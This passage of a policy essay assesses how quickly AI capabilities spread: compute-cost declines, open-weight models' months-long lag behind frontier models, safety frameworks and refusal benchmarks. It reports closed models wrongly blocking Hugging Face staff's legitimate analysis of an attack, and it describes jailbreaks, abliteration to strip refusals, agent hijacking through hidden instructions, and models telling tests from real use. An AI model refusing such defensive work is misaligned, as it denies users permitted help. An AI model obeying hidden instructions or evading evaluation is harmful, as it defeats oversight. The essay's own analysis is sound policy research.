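Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper, reviews the estimates and finds problems with all of them. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, so the datasets are small. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower, or considerably faster. The essay's best guess is that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

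We therefore can't tell from the estimates whether a small company will be able to afford a capability in one year or six. But even if the cost falls only threefold a year, it will have fallen by 99 per cent in a little over four years, so the reproduction premise doesn't depend on the higher estimates.

### Fixed levels and the moving frontier

Compute seems to matter far more at the frontier than below it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to the scale of their training compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Meanwhile, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. With small developers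 included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why this difference matters for policy. A policy with a frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how close developers are to artificial general intelligence can concentrate on the few largest training runs. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox. Even if that ability is extremely expensive to build at first, it soon gets cheaper, and the government has to watch more and more people.

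Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She says a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. This is a faster decline than training costs would show at the threefold yearly rate above, but she is talking about running a model rather than training one.

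The reproduction premise is about a fixed level of capability, so it can hold even if only a few companies can afford to train the newest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) apply the same reasoning to loss of control in the peer-reviewed version of their paper. Even if the leading developers correctly judge that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, the ability to create such a model spreads as compute efficiency rises.

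The starting cost matters as well as the rate of decline. If a dangerous capability first appears in a $10 billion model and the cost falls threefold a year, it will take over four years to reach $100 million. But some specialised models are cheap from the start. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, around a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could contribute to weapons development.

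### The cost of running a model

A developer that can afford to train a model may still be unable to run many copies of it. Pilz and colleagues point out that compute limits the number of copies as well as the capability of each one. This limit matters more for some dangers than others. Someone who wants advice on making a weapon needs one copy for a few conversations, but an attack on thousands of computer networks at once could need many copies.

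Prices for running models have been falling. Mertens and colleagues think the efficiency gains they measured are partly responsible, and cite Epoch AI research that found prices falling rapidly but unevenly across tasks. Developers usually charge by the token, but users care about the price of a completed task. That price can rise even as the price per token falls, because models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens.

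Suppose, for illustration, that the price of tokens falls from $10 to $2 per million, while the number used per attempt at a task rises from 1,000 to 20,000. Each attempt then costs 4 cents instead of 1 cent, although tokens are 80 per cent cheaper. But if the old model succeeded only once in ten attempts and the new one always succeeds, the cost per completed task falls from 10 cents to 4. A fall in token prices is poor evidence, by itself, that a difficult and dangerous task has become cheap.

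The critic of MIRI's estimate raised the same issue. Training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but reasoning models shift some of that cost to running the model. The critic conceded that running a model on today's tasks costs so little that the expense wouldn't matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous, but thought models were still far from that level of danger and that running costs would matter for harder tasks. This limits the reproduction premise, although running costs can also fall once someone has shown that a task is possible.

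### When an old capability stops being dangerous

The reproduction premise also matters less if an ability is dangerous only while nobody else has a better one. Hacking is partly like this, because defenders can use a newer model to find and fix the flaws that an older model would exploit. The danger then stays near the frontier, where followers find it hardest to compete. Toner accepts that this defence can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads.

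Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. An ability of this kind stays dangerous after more capable models appear, so the access effect keeps adding people who could misuse it.

### Will the gains reach everyone?

The access effect depends on efficiency gains spreading, but leading developers now publish much less about their methods. Mertens and colleagues found that techniques specific to individual companies contributed about as much to the 50-fold saving as progress shared across the field. The shared part alone comes to about 7.5-fold, so a follower without the companies' private methods would have gained much less. They conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Many of their compute figures for leading proprietary models are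 outside estimates, but the main results held when they removed these estimates.

Some efficiency gains also depend on having a large budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested which inventions had made language models more efficient. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than 90 per cent. Transformers, however, were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network, at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one, and their advantage grew with scale.

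Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of the gains they can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. If they are right, part of the historical rate of progress came from developers scaling up inventions they already had, and a fixed capability won't necessarily keep getting cheaper at that rate. However, Epoch AI points out that they extrapolate to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸.

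The small savings that Gundlach and colleagues found at low compute seem to conflict with the 50-fold fall for a modest score. Better data could explain the difference, because they mostly tested network design. Epoch AI suspects that data explain most recent progress, partly through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute, excluding the compute used to train the original.

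A follower saves this much only if a stronger model already exists and the follower can access its answers or weights. The yearly factor g therefore depends partly on what the leading developers release and how well they protect their models.

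## How far behind the leading models are the followers?

Falling costs show when followers could afford a capability, but not when they build it. Researchers measure the lag more directly by giving leading and following models the same tests and comparing release dates. Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

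### Measuring a lag

The simplest way to measure an open model's lag is to count the time from when a closed model first matched or exceeded its score to when the open model was released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) does this for a series of open models. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

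A figure like this describes the gap only on the day of release. Followers release new models every few months, and the leaders keep improving in between. Epoch AI therefore calculates an average gap over a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

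Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule gave an average lag of four months, but it is lenient, since a model can score lower in most samples and still count as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average was six months.

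The choice of rule also affects the estimated lag of individual models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5.1 (149.7) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release. But its margin of error overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, so under the lenient rule the two could count as level.

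The estimated gap also depends on who counts as a follower. Open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3.6 Plus and has not published its weights, while OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some smaller models. A company can also be both a leader and a follower. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, within days of each other.

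### What the main measurements found

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both evaluated GLM-5.2, though UK AISI's report covers only hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes two more from the autumn.

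| Who measured, and when | Followers | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
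| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. UK AISI also used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and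 had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model lags on long attacks, although UK AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The lag in hacking was longer in 2025, when UK AISI's internal tests put open models 6 to 10 months behind. It may have lengthened again since July, judging by Epoch's October figure, but Epoch uses different tests, so its figure is hard to compare with UK AISI's July result. A longer lag would not be surprising, because in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. UK AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

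*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, put the lag at six months to a year. Zhang traces the figure to Epoch, but the Epoch study Zhang cites covers models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, which match frontier performance within a year or less. The longer figure doesn't contradict Epoch's four months, because people limited to a home computer are a different group of followers from people who can rent servers.

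Open models initially lagged further behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis using the WeirdML benchmark, found that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, and the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, followed four months later.

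### Why the tests disagree

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches models about two months older. CAISI found that it matches GPT-5, which is about eight months older. The two estimates differ mostly because they use different benchmarks.

Saturated benchmarks, on which good models already score close to the maximum, make followers look level with leaders. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100. The gap was much larger on harder tests. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they scored 46 and 79.

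PortBench is also private, which protects it from developers who train their models on material resembling public tests. Such training can raise a benchmark score without improving general ability. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones. It says its four-month estimate may therefore be too short. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60.

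CAISI works for a government that competes with China, which is a reason to check its methods. It chose all its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. Poor hosting can make an open model look worse than it is. To rule this out, CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

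Other choices in the methods may make the estimated lag too long or too short. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. But every method dates a leading model's capability from the model's public release, and leading companies sometimes hold models back, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Epoch gives unreleased models as another reason the true lag may be longer than its estimate.

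Benchmarks may also miss how well a model works in practice, but the evidence on practical performance has shifted in the followers' favour. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. This is a judgement by industry analysts rather than a measurement.

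### Kimi K3 and the meaning of "release"

A release date can refer to several events, and which one it refers to affects who can do what with the model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Nobody outside the company had the weights yet when Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described it as one of the largest open-weight models ever, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said China appeared to be "rapidly erasing" America's lead.

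At first, customers used K3 on Moonshot's servers, paying $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This arrangement lets the developer monitor requests, block users and withdraw the model, but the developer also has to supply the computing power. Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by a Bank of Italy economist. K3 also produced text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 and used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to finish the same set of tests.

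Moonshot had scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July, eleven days after the announcement, and has since published them with a technical report. TechInformed reported that the licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, although some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. People who ignore the licence can still use the model, because Moonshot can't take the files back.

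Even with the weights, running K3 requires dozens of high-end chips, so most people will continue to use it through a company that hosts it. But anyone able to rent that hardware could run it privately from the day the weights appeared.

Eleven days make little difference to a lag of several months. The distinction would matter more if a developer sold access for half a year before publishing the weights, or never published them. The lag between open and closed models would then be long, even though the lag between Chinese and American models was short. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July that Chinese companies would stop publishing the weights of their best models rather soon, because the Chinese government would not want advanced hacking tools to be widely available either.

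K3's overall ranking hides how far it trails the best models at hacking. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at release, third in the world behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In hacking tests a week later, K3 had to write programs that exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the most capable hacking models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

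In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but well behind the 28.5 of the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, so these results are preliminary.

K3 soon fell from near the top, and by mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

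### How many developers are near the frontier?

The numbers premise depends on how many developers can reach a given level. Epoch's ECI scores from late May 2026 allow a rough count, which depends on how close to the top score counts as near. The highest score was 159.4, for GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Distance from the top score | American developers | Chinese developers | Total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
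| Up to 8 points | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | Moonshot | 5 |
| Up to 10 points | The same four | Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | 7 |
| Up to 13 points | The same four and xAI | Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek | 9 |

xAI's score comes from a model released in July 2025, and DeepSeek's from one released in December 2025. DeepSeek had already released V4 Pro, which had no ECI score yet, so DeepSeek was probably closer to the frontier than the table suggests.

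OpenAI's o3 had passed the level of the bottom row by April 2025, so at least nine developers were within about a year of the leader. Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors would gain a world-destroying capability within two years of the first. Followers have caught up faster than that on the abilities that benchmarks measure today. A capability that required far more compute might spread more slowly.

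After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI (2025) noted that an increasing number of Chinese companies were building models at the frontier of open-weight AI. But the number of companies near the global frontier is still closer to ten than to a hundred. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report of more than 1,100 large language models in China. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, were Chinese.

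### A short lag can hide a large gap

The gap in ability between the leading models and their followers is roughly the lag in months multiplied by the speed at which the leaders improve. If the lag stays at six months but the leaders start improving twice as fast, the followers will be twice as far behind in ability.

Epoch found that open models were four months behind on average in early 2026 and scored 8 points lower, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. It compares the score gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month estimate is shorter partly because Epoch uses a lenient rule for catching up.

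CAISI's results put the gap in more practical terms. CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI then reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 10^(460/400), or 14 times, as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves once in a hundred attempts, GPT-5.5 would succeed about once in eight.

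Measurements from autumn 2026 conflict on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3 per cent on LiveBench, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a small gap in score can mean a lag of many months if progress on the benchmark has slowed. The Bloomberg analyst also cautioned that such rankings shift.

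By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These scores aren't comparable with K3's 57 in July because Artificial Analysis had since changed its scoring. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware expected the lag to reach as much as nine months if American companies' measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further, though nobody has yet measured a lag that long in the newest models. Curbs on renting chips abroad had already disrupted at least one Chinese company's release schedule.

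Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks such measurements get too little attention in public debate. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or even winning.

For the reproduction premise, the lag in time matters more than the gap in ability, because followers only have to reach the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. A lag of nine months instead of four would delay that by five months. Some abilities that the leading models have already surpassed are dangerous now. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which it had placed six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, could exploit flaws in Firefox after the browser's makers had published the fixes but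 before users had received them. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost about $1,000.

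## Do developers who catch up take the same precautions?

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. It had trained GLM-5.3 in controlled environments to find software flaws. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and would give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. OpenAI and Anthropic still control who can use their strongest hacking models.

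The first half of the carelessness premise is that some developers will not take precautions voluntarily. Z.ai's case shows how hard this can be to judge. Z.ai, one of the developers catching up, tested its model, found a danger and held the model back, then released it to everyone two weeks later.

Outsiders can read the policies and test results that a developer publishes, and they can send its models dangerous requests and count the refusals. They usually can't see how well it protects its weights from theft, or which tests it ran but didn't report. Most comparisons of leading developers with those catching up therefore rely on published documents and refusal rates.

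### Safety frameworks

A developer's main public promise is usually its frontier safety framework, which sets out which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Zhang describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments. A company might offer a model only to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might not release it publicly if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic decided with Mythos because of its hacking ability. Nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

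At least 12 companies had a safety framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and adds that most such measures remain voluntary. Only about nine developers were within a year of the leader, so frameworks have clearly spread beyond the top three.

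The quality of companies' safety frameworks varies widely. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their frameworks. The other five companies got a D+ or lower, and two of them failed.

A company can also publish a framework and not visibly apply it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publish one. At that time, the French company Mistral had published only a method for moderating what users type, with no further testing of capabilities. One company could therefore decide that a model was too dangerous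 to release, and another could release a similar model after minimal evaluation.

These promises have rarely been tested under pressure, and Zhang doubts anyone can yet tell whether they would hold. The early signs are poor. Reviewers for the institute's next index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

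Even a company that keeps its promises needs tests that produce clear results, and the leaders' own tests increasingly don't. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added stronger protections to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Zhang writes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. In these cases, the leaders' frameworks required the company to show that a model was safe enough or add protection, while a developer without a framework can treat the same unclear result as permission to release.

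#### Frameworks in China

Some of the leaders' methods have reached China. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tests models for severe risks in seven areas. It sorts the results by red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning. A 2026 follow-up with the same title added a test of whether a model can copy itself when resources are short, and tried out countermeasures. The laboratory isn't one of the companies near the frontier, so its work shows that Chinese researchers know how to run such tests, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba runs them before a release.

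Z.ai has gone further than most. In 2026 it published guidance with Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance in China. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapt the Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines to open-weight models. They argue that developers who plan to publish weights should react to warning signs earlier than those who keep them, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. They deliberately leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it more likely. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai.

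This guidance is for the whole field and doesn't commit Z.ai to a particular threshold or to holding back a particular model. Still, Z.ai's practice changed within a few months. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it reported no results of its own on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI. Two months later it measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability, announced the danger and delayed releasing the weights.

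### Outside ratings

In the latest independent ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of experts grades nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 points and an F none, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI failed with 0.65 points, as did DeepSeek with 0.47, and Mistral.

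Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai and Alibaba are fifth and sixth, ahead of xAI and Mistral. Whether a follower is American, European or Chinese doesn't seem to determine how careful it is. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one.

If the ratings are roughly right, the first half of the carelessness premise is true of current developers. A panel of experts gave failing grades to the safety practices of three of nine well-known companies, and smaller or more secretive developers, which aren't among the nine, may be worse.

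The ratings favour companies that publish a lot. They rely on public data and on what the companies tell the institute, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, so a company that took great care in secret would score badly. eWEEK adds that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model behaves, because they mix technical assessment with governance and transparency. In the winter edition, one company got an A- for information sharing, but no company got better than a D for existential safety, meaning preparations for keeping far more capable systems under control. The leaders therefore have almost no advantage in the area that matters most to the loss-of-control version of the argument.

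### What the models refuse

Outsiders can test directly whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results depend less on what a company chooses to disclose. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which the institute used as an indicator, averages five tests into a score between 0 and 1. Nearly all the variation comes from one test, HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, so the average can hide most of the difference between models.

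| Developer and model | Average of five tests | HarmBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. On HarmBench, Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, did no better than Meta, and an American company that keeps its flagship models closed had the lowest score. The figures date from November 2025, when nobody had evaluated the models of Z.ai or Alibaba.

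Refusal rates vary more widely in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models refused high-risk biological requests that they should refuse. The rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41 per cent, and its older Claude Sonnet 4 only 28 per cent. *BioTIER* attributes this to Anthropic's policy of reserving its stricter safeguards for its most capable models. That policy is defensible, since a weaker model is less useful to someone building a weapon, so a low refusal rate isn't always a sign of neglect. It is harder to defend DeepSeek-V3.1's low rate this way, because it was one of its maker's most capable models when it came out.

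*ABC-Bench* (2026) gave models longer biology tasks that required tools. On the task that prompted the most refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. The open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 refused little or nothing, as did Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models beat the median human participant, so people would have reason to want these abilities.

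#### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In 2026 SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one of its tests unfinished.

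SaferAI used a version of GLM-5.2 hosted on someone else's servers. The host could have added filters, but if it did, they didn't stop these tasks. In July, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, with more mixed results.

CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 30 single requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals, which often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working attack step by step, with no malicious purpose stated, and it never refused. GLM-5.2 evidently reacts more to the user's stated purpose than to the work itself, so an attacker who doesn't reveal his intentions would get help.

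GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI checked whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. It tested the American models in their public versions, with the companies' extra filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. Those filters therefore account for part of the difference, though someone choosing which model to misuse would still face all of it.

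Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well on one measure, resistance to hijacking. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. None of the public hijacking methods that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed ones.

#### Hacking requests are harder to judge

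The leaders' refusals are less consistent on hacking than on biology. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models from American companies. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused everything, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 per cent of the time. In another, six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused nothing. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62 per cent. Given these results, GLM-5.2's failure to refuse looks less specific to developers who are catching up.

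Attacking a computer system and defending it often involve the same work, so a model that refuses to help with attacks will often refuse to help with defence too. After a break-in in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish open-weight models, tried to analyse the attack with closed models such as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some users therefore have legitimate reasons to prefer a model that refuses less, and a developer who catches up can win customers by supplying one.

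### Why a maker's care doesn't travel with the weights

Refusal tests measure the safeguards a developer built into its model. Users of a closed model encounter roughly those same safeguards, but whoever downloads an open-weight model decides which ones to keep.

Filters and monitoring are separate programs that run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the download. The downloaded weights do include trained refusals, but anyone with some skill can remove them. Practitioners call one common method abliteration. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't test versions with the refusals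 removed.

A disaster with a closed model requires a careless developer, or a careful one whose safeguards fail. A developer that releases open weights can be careful in every other respect and still let thousands of strangers decide whether to keep its safeguards. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its security partners time to find and fix flaws. But the refusals Z.ai strengthened in that time protect people who use the model as supplied, and do little against someone who wants to remove them.

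Publishing the weights also takes away the developer's ability to notice misuse and respond. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had banned and reported accounts that used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could do this only because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls. If someone finds a flaw in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that it works only for people who choose to install it. Licences are a weak substitute. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

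Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on harmless, commonly used data weakened its refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service may not test for this afterwards.

Closed models are safer than open-weight models, but not enormously so. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, bypass the safeguards of leading models about half the time. Unlike open developers, closed developers can then block the attacker and fix the weakness. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the added danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

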